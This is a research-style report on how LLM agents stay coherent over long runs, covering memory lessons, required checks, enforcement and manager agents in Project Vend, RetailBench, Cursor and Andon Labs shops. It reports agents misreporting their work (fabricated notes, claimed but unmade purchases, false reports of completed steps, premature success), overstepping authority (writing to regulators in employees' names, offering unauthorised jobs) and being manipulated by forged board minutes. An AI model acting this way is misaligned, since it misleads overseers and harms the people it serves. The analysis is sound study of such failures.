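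Failures rose by 68 points when the altered record was the only evidence, but by 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer. The model was poor at finding the cause of these failures. It saw nothing wrong in two thirds of cases, and when it received feedback, it mostly blamed the way it had answered, because the record it cited seemed to support the answer. The test covered only 20 scenes and one model, but it gives builders a good reason to keep original messages and receipts alongside the agent's notes on them.

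Errors can also multiply when an agent reuses its past work. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. Each agent stored finished tasks and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled an old one, the agent tended to copy the old output, including its mistakes, and then stored the result as another example.

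To check that the mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its own outputs with correct ones. The agent did better immediately. When the agent used its own outputs and stored everything, it fell further behind the corrected version as the run continued.

A false lesson can spread errors in a similar way, even after someone deletes it. Suppose the agent in the drinks example wrongly records that its wholesaler does not deliver, and buys from a more expensive supplier for a month. Its builder then deletes the false lesson, but the log still shows a month of successful orders, all from the second supplier. When the agent next reviews its log, it may conclude that only the second supplier is reliable, which repeats the original error in a different form. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in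 *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

They split the risk into three probabilities: q, the chance that the records used to write a new lesson come from a time when the agent was following a bad one; α, the chance that the new lesson is then also bad; and η, the chance that the scaffold then stores it. The chance that a bad lesson leads to another stored bad lesson in this way is q × α × η. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 90%, that is 18% for each new lesson. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the old records, so q falls only as new records replace them. Checking new lessons before storing them lowers η.

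The direct evidence that errors in stored lessons carry over into new ones is weak so far. Wang and colleagues called a lesson suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons written from records of tasks that used a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But some lessons may have looked suspect only because they came up on harder tasks.

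The experiments on storage are more informative. Three models practised on household, shopping and science tasks for ten rounds and then took a separate test. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, a plain ReAct agent succeeded in about 41% of tests, an agent that stored lessons in 49.0%, and one that stored only records of past attempts in 53.5%. An agent that stored both succeeded in 49.3%. Storing lessons therefore helped on average, but less than storing the raw records they came from.

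The best method scored 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote fresh advice for a task when past results suggested that advice would help, and discarded the advice afterwards. When the scaffold stored the advice instead, Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Discarding advice keeps bad rules from affecting later tasks, but it also loses useful ones. These tasks last at most 50 steps, so they do not show how the method would work over months of running one shop.

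A wrong skill may do little harm at first. On 30 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. With wrong skills, it completed about one task fewer than with none. As with the stored skills in AgenticSTS, the sample is too small to measure the benefit of good skills well.

### Checking, deleting and dating lessons

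Xiong and colleagues tested their three agents with checks before storage and with several kinds of deletion, mostly using the older model GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the scaffold kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
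| Tasks that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, minus examples with a poor record | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus examples rarely retrieved | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, minus examples with a poor record | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

One rule removed a stored example if the tasks that used it tended to go badly. This helped all three agents when the scaffold could compare results with known answers. When a model judged the results instead, the same rule lowered the network agent's score by more than seven points, because the judge sometimes threw out good examples. A builder should therefore improve how results are checked before adding deletion. A shop has no answer key, but some facts, such as whether the goods arrived, don't depend on the agent's opinion.

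Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 review each new skill before it was stored. With this check, an agent doing simulated shopping succeeded 46.0% of the time, up from 38.7%. But when they added the approved skills to the method that normally discards its advice, success fell from 56% to 44%. A skill can pass a reasonable check and still be worse than advice written for the task at hand. The paper doesn't report how much either result varied between runs.

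Pruning did less well. Every second round, a scaffold called AutoRefine deleted the 20% of its well-used skills that scored worst on success and use combined. It did better than keeping all lessons in one of six settings, the same in one and worse in four. AutoRefine also retrieves and writes skills differently, so pruning may not be the cause of the worse results.

Deleting entries the agent rarely retrieves mainly saves space. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 examples to 302 with no loss of accuracy. It gives little protection against a harmful lesson, because a line such as "this wholesaler does not deliver" will never be deleted if the agent reads it every morning.

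An expiry date can remove a line that the agent uses every day. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that a memory is out of date, was built with a procedure that could set such dates, in which a model estimates the latest date on which a fact would still hold. The model calculates an exact date from a phrase like "for six weeks", uses common sense for a temporary condition, and picks a date far in the future for a lasting change such as a move to another city. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a check based on new evidence instead of age. It compares a new fact with the stored facts it most resembles, and if they conflict, it treats the new one as current and marks the old one as superseded.

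The second method can't help the agent that has stopped ordering from its wholesaler, because that agent gets no new facts about deliveries. If the line instead expires after two weeks, the agent tries the wholesaler again, risking one failed order to find out whether it can use that supplier. Claude Opus 4.8's rule about traffic has no natural expiry date, so the agent would need to schedule a test, for example by putting ten products back on sale and checking whether the others sold less. In MerchantBench a new listing takes 14 days to reach normal exposure, so a fair test would take about a month.

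## Adding business records and required checks

An agent's notes and lessons contain only what it chose to write. A builder can instead keep facts such as the cost of each item in ordinary business software, and require the agent to look them up before it acts. Anthropic did both in a real shop, and the shop's results improved. But Anthropic made many other changes at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the records and checks alone.

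### A shop run from notes

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and talked on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius had a notes tool because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

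The shop lost money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without research and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. It also gave out many discount codes. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

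On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next day it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work. The false note may have helped end the episode, but Anthropic could not explain what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

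Claudius recovered, so this was not a breakdown by the definition used here. It kept working for the whole month, and its failures were mostly bad deals. Phase one is therefore a baseline for how well an agent trades, but not for how long it can run before breaking down.

### What Anthropic changed

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes phase two. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5, with revised instructions and the following additions.

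| Addition | Problem in phase one | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Claudius had trouble with learning and memory | Software tracks customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Visible purchase costs | It sold items below cost | The stock list always shows what Claudius paid |
| Web browser and deeper search | It quoted prices without research | Claudius can read prices and delivery details on sellers' websites |
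| Payment links | It sent customers to an invented account | Claudius can collect the money before it orders |
| Reminders | Its plan to end discounts lapsed within days | Claudius can set a prompt for a later time |
| Required check before a quote | It offered low prices and over-optimistic delivery times | Claudius has to research both before it answers |

Some of these pairings are inferred. Anthropic explains payment links differently, saying that customers might otherwise not pay for goods Claudius had already ordered. It does not say which failure the reminders were meant to address. No addition was aimed at the episode in which Claudius claimed to be a person.

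In the earlier drinks order, the agent paid $70 for 96 cans, or about 73 cents each. By Friday the wholesaler's confirmation has left its context window, so if a customer offers 60 cents for a can, the agent can't tell that it would lose money unless it wrote the cost down and looks it up. If the stock list shows the 73-cent cost beside the cans, the agent can see the loss without having to remember what it paid.

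Customer records can do the same for open orders and promises. Entries that the software creates from a payment or delivery should match what happened, but those the agent types in can be wrong or out of date, just like notes. Letting the agent design the records may not help. In an interview for Latent Space's *Reality*, the founders of Andon Labs said that agents building their own inventory tools tended to make them too complex and add things they didn't need.

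Anthropic counts the required check among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. This tended to make prices higher and waits longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic calls this "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but the method it describes is a prompt, which a model can fail to follow. Purchases, by contrast, had to go through a person because Claudius had no access to a payment interface.

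### Why a required check might work where a note does not

The required check may have worked because the customer's request triggers the research, although Anthropic did not test this explanation. A note about the price of tungsten helps only if Claudius thinks to open it while a customer is waiting. The note could also be months old, whereas the check gives the agent the current price. Luna, the shop manager that forgot its own attendance policy, might have benefited from a similar rule to look up the policy after every late arrival.

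The check may also make it easier for Claudius to refuse a discount. Without it, the most recent text about the price in Claudius's context could be a customer's argument for a lower one. After the research, the context also contains a supplier's price that Claudius can compare with the offer.

### Did the changes make the shop profitable?

Anthropic says the changes largely eliminated weeks with a negative profit margin. Its chart of the shop's performance marks when Claudius received customer records and when new machines opened in San Francisco, New York and London. In the caption, Anthropic writes that the changes "seem to have stabilized and, eventually, improved" the business, but it does not attribute any particular rise to the customer records.

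The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the chart of weekly profits. The shop made heavy losses in April and May 2025, and its results then fluctuated until October, when they became consistently positive. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Its report doesn't give the date the shop switched to that model, but a better model could explain much of the autumn improvement.

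There are other explanations too. Anthropic rewrote the prompts, which it says helped reduce unwise discounts, and added a manager agent called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes. Anthropic also reports that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The weekly figures combine all locations, so a profit in one office can hide a loss in another.

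No control shop ran the old setup over the same months. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried the setups from both phases, but neither they nor Anthropic tested customer records or the required check separately. The evidence therefore shows only that trading was much better with all the changes together, including better models. It doesn't show that any of the additions delayed a breakdown, since Anthropic did not report a lasting one in either phase.

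### Deals that passed the check

An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager agent were ready to go ahead. The manager had looked up two wholesalers, found that one charged 50 to 80 cents a pound, and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents. Then another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and the manager cancelled the plan.

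The agents had researched the price, so a rule to check prices before quoting would not have stopped this deal. Nobody had told them to check whether a contract was legal. A required check covers the mistakes its author expected, and employees who enjoy testing an agent will look for others.

In another case, an employee reported that people were stealing from the fridge. Claudius asked the employee to act as its security officer and offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone and backed down when another employee said so. Human control over payments might have stopped Claudius from paying the wages, but it couldn't prevent the offer, because Claudius made it in an ordinary message.

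### Showing, telling and enforcing

Controlled tests can separate effects that were mixed together in Anthropic's shop. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) kept the model and task the same and changed only how the agent received its record of the work. A simulated user gives the agent a procurement project with, for example, ten steps, some of which depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and brings up finished ones again. To succeed, the agent must carry out every eligible step once, repeat a step only when told to, and do nothing else. The table shows the share of 128 projects in which the agent made no mistakes.

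| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist, shown every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction every turn, based on the record | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The same instruction, and a program that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but agents still acted against it. In one project, it listed an insurance certificate as done, and the agent mentioned this in its reply but then booked the certificate again. Agents in YC-Bench similarly ignored correct notes in their prompts. An instruction such as "already done" helped much more than the checklist, because the agent no longer had to work out what the record meant for the current request.

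Agents also did better with a checklist they wrote themselves. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of projects when it kept its own list, compared with 55% when it used the accurate one. This fits Backlund and Petersson's suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have benefited from writing daily summaries it never reread.

The 98% in the last row reflects the program more than the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent that carried out every request would score 99% with the same program. For the larger model, the advantage over instructions alone is uncertain. It is no longer statistically significant if the scoring ignores step codes that the agent quotes while refusing a request, and it is small when the model reasons before each turn.

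Anthropic's required check relied on a prompt, like the instruction in the third row. How well a prompt works depends on the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested both approaches on customer-service tasks with set procedures.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that writing the procedure into the prompt gave a safety score of 94% with one model but only 45% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program enforced the procedure, both models scored 98%. A builder who relies on a check written into the prompt should therefore test it again after switching models, especially to a cheaper one.

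### What enforcement can and can't fix

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested enforced checks on simulated airline bookings. The booking tools carry out any properly formatted request, even one the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of failures left the bookings wrong without any error message. Reddy and colleagues added four small programs that compare a requested change with the database and the policy before it goes through. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 attempts per condition, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750.

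Nearly all of the gain came from one of the four programs, which blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow. All 161 of its refusals were correct, while another program's were correct only 5% of the time. A builder should therefore count correct and incorrect refusals for each check, since a good overall result can hide a check that mostly blocks valid actions.

After a check blocks a wrong action, the agent may still not find the right one. In the 26 tasks where a check was triggered at least once, success rose from 14% to 33%, so two thirds of attempts still failed. The checks also added little in a retail test where the tools already block forbidden changes.

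Enforcement can also create new failures. In 70 of the 86 cases where the program in Zhang and colleagues' test refused a step, the smaller model replied as if it had done the work. The forbidden action didn't happen, but the user got a false report. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn removed these false reports without lowering success.

Errors in the record do more damage when a program enforces it. An average of 0.8 deliberate errors per project lowered success from 98% to 72%, and an average of 1.9 lowered it to 41%. Rewording the users' requests also lowered success with enforcement, from 100% to 78%, because the program sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. Agents that had only the conversation or a checklist did not get clearly worse when requests were reworded.

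Enforcement did worst when the decision depended on judgement. In a test called PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to act. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only the conversation and 72% with a checklist, but 55% when a program enforced its own reading of the text.

For a shop, this suggests enforcing rules that software can check against reliable records, such as a ban on selling below cost. Deciding whether an onion contract is legal takes judgement, so it would be safer to send unusual contracts to a person.

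### Records and checks in longer runs

These controlled tests are short compared with running a shop for months. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) used runs of 200 to 400 actions in puzzle games that the agent has to work out for itself. In the full system, ordinary code stores the agent's plan and keeps it in force. Switching off this storage raised the rate at which the agent abandoned its plan from 0% to 100%, but this was in one game, and only two of the three runs without storage produced a measurable result.

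The agent completed no levels in any of Arjmandi's 52 runs, with or without the store. Code can make an agent follow its plan, but that doesn't help much if the plan is bad.

The longest runs with business records are the 180-day vending simulations in *AutoVend*, where all the machines share one warehouse. The agents can search full records of stock, sales and finances at any time, and they get a summary every morning that includes the stock in each machine. In one run, Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and planned deliveries to seven machines without checking that the particular products were available. The simulator rejected all 49 parts of the plan, and the agent ended the day and waited for its next order to arrive.

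The rejection worked as an enforced check, since it kept impossible deliveries out of the records. But it came after the agent had made its plan, and it did not lead the agent to make a better one that day. In another Kimi K3 run, the agent ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units. The simulator allowed the order because it was possible, though wasteful.

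Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, often while the warehouse held products for them. The agent may have left some machines empty deliberately, because each visit costs 35 yuan, but these cases show that having a record of an empty shelf doesn't ensure that the agent refills it.

A rule-based program that calculates every order from current stock, recent sales and incoming deliveries finished with about 211,000 yuan. Four of the five models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the program, with 309,000. The program also has a sound method for forecasting demand, so its lead over those four models can't be due only to consistent checking.

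Every agent in *AutoVend* had the same records and faced the same rejections, so the benchmark can't show what effect either had. *AutoVend* leaves a controlled test of required stock checks to future work. Such a test could require the agent in half of the runs to check the available stock of each product before planning any deliveries. It should count empty machines as well as rejected plans, because the check could eliminate rejected plans without reducing the number of empty machines.

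## Adding a manager or specialist agents

A second agent might notice a mistake that no required check covers, or take over part of the work so the first agent has less to keep track of. But it might also agree with a bad decision, and it takes tokens that the first agent could have used.

### Three ways to divide the work

Builders mostly use one of three designs: a manager that sets targets and approves another agent's decisions, a specialist that takes over one kind of work, or a planner that breaks a goal into tasks for other agents, called workers or executors.

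In the drinks example, a manager could see the agent's second order for cola and ask whether the first was still on its way. A purchasing specialist would handle only orders, so complaints and price changes would not push Monday's order out of its context window. A planner would decide that the shop needs cola and assign one worker to get it into the machine.

A manager helps only if it judges better than the shopkeeper or knows something the shopkeeper doesn't. Specialists and workers can help without either advantage, because each has less text to read. However, they can lose information when they hand work over. For example, a purchasing specialist may order more lemonade without knowing that the shopkeeper has decided to stop selling it.

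### A manager for Claudius

In phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent Claudius a manager named Seymour Cash. Cash had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash told Claudius to get Cash's approval for all financial decisions and set every price to leave a margin of at least 50%.

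One aim was to stop Claudius from giving so many discounts and free items. These did become rarer, but other concessions became more common.

| Concession to customers | Change after Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Free items | down by half |
| Refunds | tripled |
| Store credits | doubled |

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

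This is the clearest case in Project Vend of a failure changing form instead of going away. Customers could still get money out of the shop by asking, but more of it now went out as refunds and credits. Anthropic points out that these give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part. A builder who counted only discounts and free items would have called the manager a success. The shop kept trading throughout, so the type of bad deal changed rather than the timing of a breakdown.

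The percentages don't show whether the shop gave away more or less money overall, because that depends on how common each concession was at the start. In a hypothetical month without a manager, the shop gives 100 discounts worth $2 each, plus 20 free items, 20 refunds and 10 credits worth $10 each. The total is $700, and the changes in the table would raise it to $940. If the shop had started with only five refunds and five credits, the same changes would have cut the total from $500 to $390.

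Cash may not have caused all of these changes, since the models and tools also changed and a shop that sells more will usually give more refunds. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager.

Adding a manager also created a new problem. Staff sometimes found that the two agents had chatted all night, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated going from $0 to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, and Claudius replied with more praise and a list of achievements, including 27 notes about the journey. Each agent's enthusiasm became part of the other's context, and neither ended the conversation. Anthropic eventually solved this with firmer prompts.

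Anthropic attributes Cash's poor performance to the many blind spots it shared with Claudius, since both agents ran on the same model. It suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, and a manager with the same training may also tend to please customers. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same instructions to a manager that runs on a different model.

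### The forged board meeting

A chain of command also gives customers something new to manipulate. While employees were voting on a name for the manager, one of them persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that this colleague was now the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to give the job back to Cash.

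Journalists did something similar in November 2025, when Anthropic lent the shop to a newsroom for three weeks. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes two versions. The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. One reporter sent it more than 140 messages and got it to announce that everything would be free for two hours. A colleague, Rob Barry, then used a fake company rule to persuade it to stop charging altogether. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

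The second version used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash as its manager. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Then the reporter behind the 140 messages came back with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and told the shop to stop selling for profit.

Both agents responded well at first. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Cash said it would accept no instructions based on the minutes until one of four named people confirmed the meeting. But after talking it over with Claudius, Cash accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

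The agents had recognised the fraud but did not stick to their own check. The check also had a gap, because one of the four people was called Rob, probably the same Rob Barry who had invented the earlier rule. It would have been safer to let only Andon Labs change Cash's authority, through a channel customers could not write to, and to have a program enforce this.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. That is possible, but long arguments from persistent customers could have had the same effect even if the window had plenty of space. We also can't tell from the test whether the manager helped the shop last longer, because the model changed at the same time and the journalists had already practised tricking Claudius.

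### A specialist with its own products

Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that used its own tools to design and order T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Many of its products made a decent profit. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's charts show a margin of more than 40% on branded stress balls, the most popular custom product, but a loss of 50% on branded hats.

Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius took decisions away from Claudius, whereas Cash added an approval step to decisions Claudius still had to make.

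Merchandise may also have been a good business because employees wanted it and had few other places to buy it. To measure the benefit of a specialist, Anthropic would have needed to run the shop with Claudius selling the same merchandise and using the same design tools.

### Separating strategy from daily work

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing decisions within a simulated supermarket. Each day, the model first works as a strategist that can look at sales, stock and supplier prices but can't order anything or change a price. It writes broad goals, a list of products to focus on and suggested actions. The same model, given a different prompt, then runs the shop for the day as an executor.

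The main alternative was a single agent that reviewed each day's work and carried a written reflection into the next day. The table shows the average number of days the shop lasted in the easiest setting, which has five product categories.

| | Separate strategy | Daily reflection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 62 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58 | 53 |
| Kimi K2 | 54 | 58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 52 | 55 |
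| GPT-5 mini | 52 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 46 |
| Qwen-235B | 38 | 30 |
| Average | 56 | 51 |

Shops with a separate strategy lasted five days longer on average, but only five of the eight models improved. Without GPT-5.2, the gain falls to about three days. GPT-5.2's average equals its best result under both designs, so each average probably comes from a single run. The study planned three runs per model, but the number seems to have varied, since Grok's unrounded average of 61.75 days can't come from three runs measured in whole days.

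The number of days is also a weak measure of coherence in this simulator. The shop starts with 10,000 in cash, pays 250 a day in rent and closes after five consecutive days of unpaid rent. An agent that never bought or sold anything could pay rent for 40 days and would close around Day 45. On average, agents with a separate strategy lasted only about 11 days longer than that.

By the same calculation, an idle shop would stay open for about 55 days in the two harder settings. Seven models with a separate strategy kept it open for an average of 46 and 45 days, so on average they would have lasted longer by doing nothing.

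Other results are better signs that the separate strategy improved trading. Average daily income rose from 185 to 228, and the share of products that expired unsold fell from 10.6% to 6.1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tokens each design used, so the gain could come from the extra analysis rather than the separation.

Not every way of separating planning from action helped. Three of the models also ran the shop with Plan-and-Act, an existing planner-and-executor design. They lasted 54 days on average with it, compared with 59 with daily reflection and 63 with the new design. Zhang and colleagues argue that the new design does better because the strategy carries over from day to day and changes only once a day. However, the new design has a higher average than daily reflection only because of GPT-5.2. The other two models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, lasted longer with daily reflection.

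The separation was also looser than the paper's description of an executor that acts strictly according to the strategy. The executor's prompt calls the strategy a "reference" and lets the executor change, skip or add actions. Requiring the executor to follow the strategy strictly might give different results.

Mistakes could also pass from the strategist to the executor. Across all runs, the final daily strategies repeatedly included 14 product codes that did not exist. In one example, one of the four products the shop was supposed to focus on did not exist, and later planning treated it as real. A program could have caught this by comparing each code with the product list.

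### Planners and workers on long coding projects

Programming provides larger examples of agents working together. Wilson Lin, of the coding company Cursor, began by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan and build a web browser, and repeatedly told it to keep going. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agent lost track of its work, declared success far too early and got stuck on difficult details.

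Lin then tried giving many agents equal status and having them claim tasks in a shared file. Only one agent could edit the file at a time, and agents often failed to release it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. The agents also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

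Adding a lead agent solved some of these problems but created others. In one version, the lead had to plan, assign tasks, review code, combine the results and decide when the project was done. It began to pause at random, refused to plan, did work itself and again declared success too early. Although the work was now divided, Lin concluded that the lead agent had too many roles.

In the design that worked, a main planner writes no code and can hand part of the project to a subplanner. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the code, then sends back a report that includes any concerns or surprises. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 code changes an hour. Lin had also tried an agent that checked and combined the workers' code, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

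This is good evidence that many agents can stay organised for a week, but it doesn't show that one agent would have broken down sooner with the same number of tokens. Lin set out to use ten times as much computation in the hope of getting ten times as much done. Lin had also switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. By then the earlier setup could build a simple browser, and the main objection to using one agent for the full version was the time it would take.

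The larger system did not eliminate drift either. Lin writes that it still needed periodic fresh starts. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that the resulting browser "fell far short of polished software".

In July 2026, Cursor tested a redesigned agent system against the old one. Both had to build a version of the database program SQLite from its manual, without seeing the original code or the tests used to score the result. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports the results.

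| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed after four hours, all model combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Conflicting changes, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code, Claude Opus 4.8 as planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

Every version of the new system later passed all the tests. Both systems used planners and workers, so the difference came from how well the agents coordinated. Two planners had sometimes built the same feature in different ways without knowing about each other. Cursor had agents record decisions in shared design documents, linked the code to those decisions, and used a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

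Even while it was failing, the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours with Grok 4.5, about 70 times as many as the new system.

Cursor's experiment doesn't compare a team with a single agent, because even the runs it calls "solo" used many agents, with one model both planning and doing the work. Total token use also varied, from 2.6 billion to 14.7 billion. The clearest practical benefit of using two models was a lower price. Using Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work cost $1,339, while using Opus for both cost $5,153.

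A fair comparison would give a single agent as many tokens as the whole group uses and let it use the extra tokens to check its own work. Project Vend and RetailBench didn't make this comparison either, so none of these studies shows that several agents stay coherent longer than one agent with the same number of tokens.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

Andon Labs has also used teams of agents in its shops and cafés, where employees do the physical work. Each business has a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

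The lead agent in San Francisco is Luna, whose forgotten attendance policy came up earlier. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna told Sherwood News that it handles strategy, hiring, purchasing and pricing, with advice from a board at Andon Labs. It hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

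Within two weeks of opening in April 2026, the shop had problems with staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

An agent named Mona runs the café in Stockholm and manages two baristas over Slack. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. That figure is before wages, rent and ingredients, so it doesn't show whether the café made a profit. Mona also found some unusual sources of income, such as a startup that paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

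Mona also missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to pay for expensive emergency deliveries. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 in delivery fees, and it wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. The café still passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

A purchasing specialist should prevent mistakes like missed deadlines and repeated orders. But it is unclear whether Mona already had sub-agents in those two weeks, so these mistakes don't show that specialists failed.

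Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says that its agents do best in simple businesses, such as vending machines. In a test with about 25 journalists from Fortune, another of the company's agents, Vendo, had to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson said that Vendo does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

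That is an argument for giving different requests to different agents, but it also shows a risk of adding a manager. A manager that read only Vendo's notes would have concluded that the items were on their way.

### When a second agent adds information

A second opinion helps more when the two agents make different mistakes. If each agent accepts 20% of the bad deals customers offer, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of those deals get past both (0.2 × 0.2).

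Now suppose that both agents run on the same model, which has a blind spot for 10% of bad deals and always accepts them. To accept 20% overall, each agent must also accept about 11% of the rest by chance. About 11% of bad deals then get past both:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11

The second agent still catches almost half of the first one's mistakes, but adding more copies of the same model couldn't bring the figure below 10%. A different model might not have the same blind spot, though models with similar training may share many weaknesses.

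Agents can also make different mistakes because they see different evidence. Cursor tried one reviewer that saw everything a worker had done, one that saw only the result, and one that saw only the code as a whole. The Decoder reports that none caught every problem, but together they were more reliable.

In the drinks example, a manager that reads only the claim "the wholesaler has failed to deliver" will probably approve a new order from another supplier. If it opens the inbox or asks a person to look in storage, it can learn that the cans have arrived. Human staff often provide this kind of information. When Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, the café's staff had to point out the problem.

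A second agent can also lose its independence during a discussion. Cash's first response to the forged minutes was sound, but it changed its mind after talking to the agent it was supposed to supervise. A scaffold could reduce this risk by having the manager check the original evidence and record a decision before seeing the other agent's opinion, and by requiring new evidence to reverse that decision.

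A builder can test whether the second agent justifies the extra tokens by recording each decision before and after review. The record should show how many bad decisions the reviewer stopped, how many good ones it blocked, and how many bad ones went through in another form. In Claudius's shop, that would have meant adding the costs of discounts, free items, refunds and credits together.

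## Maps, goal lists and helper agents in Pokémon runs

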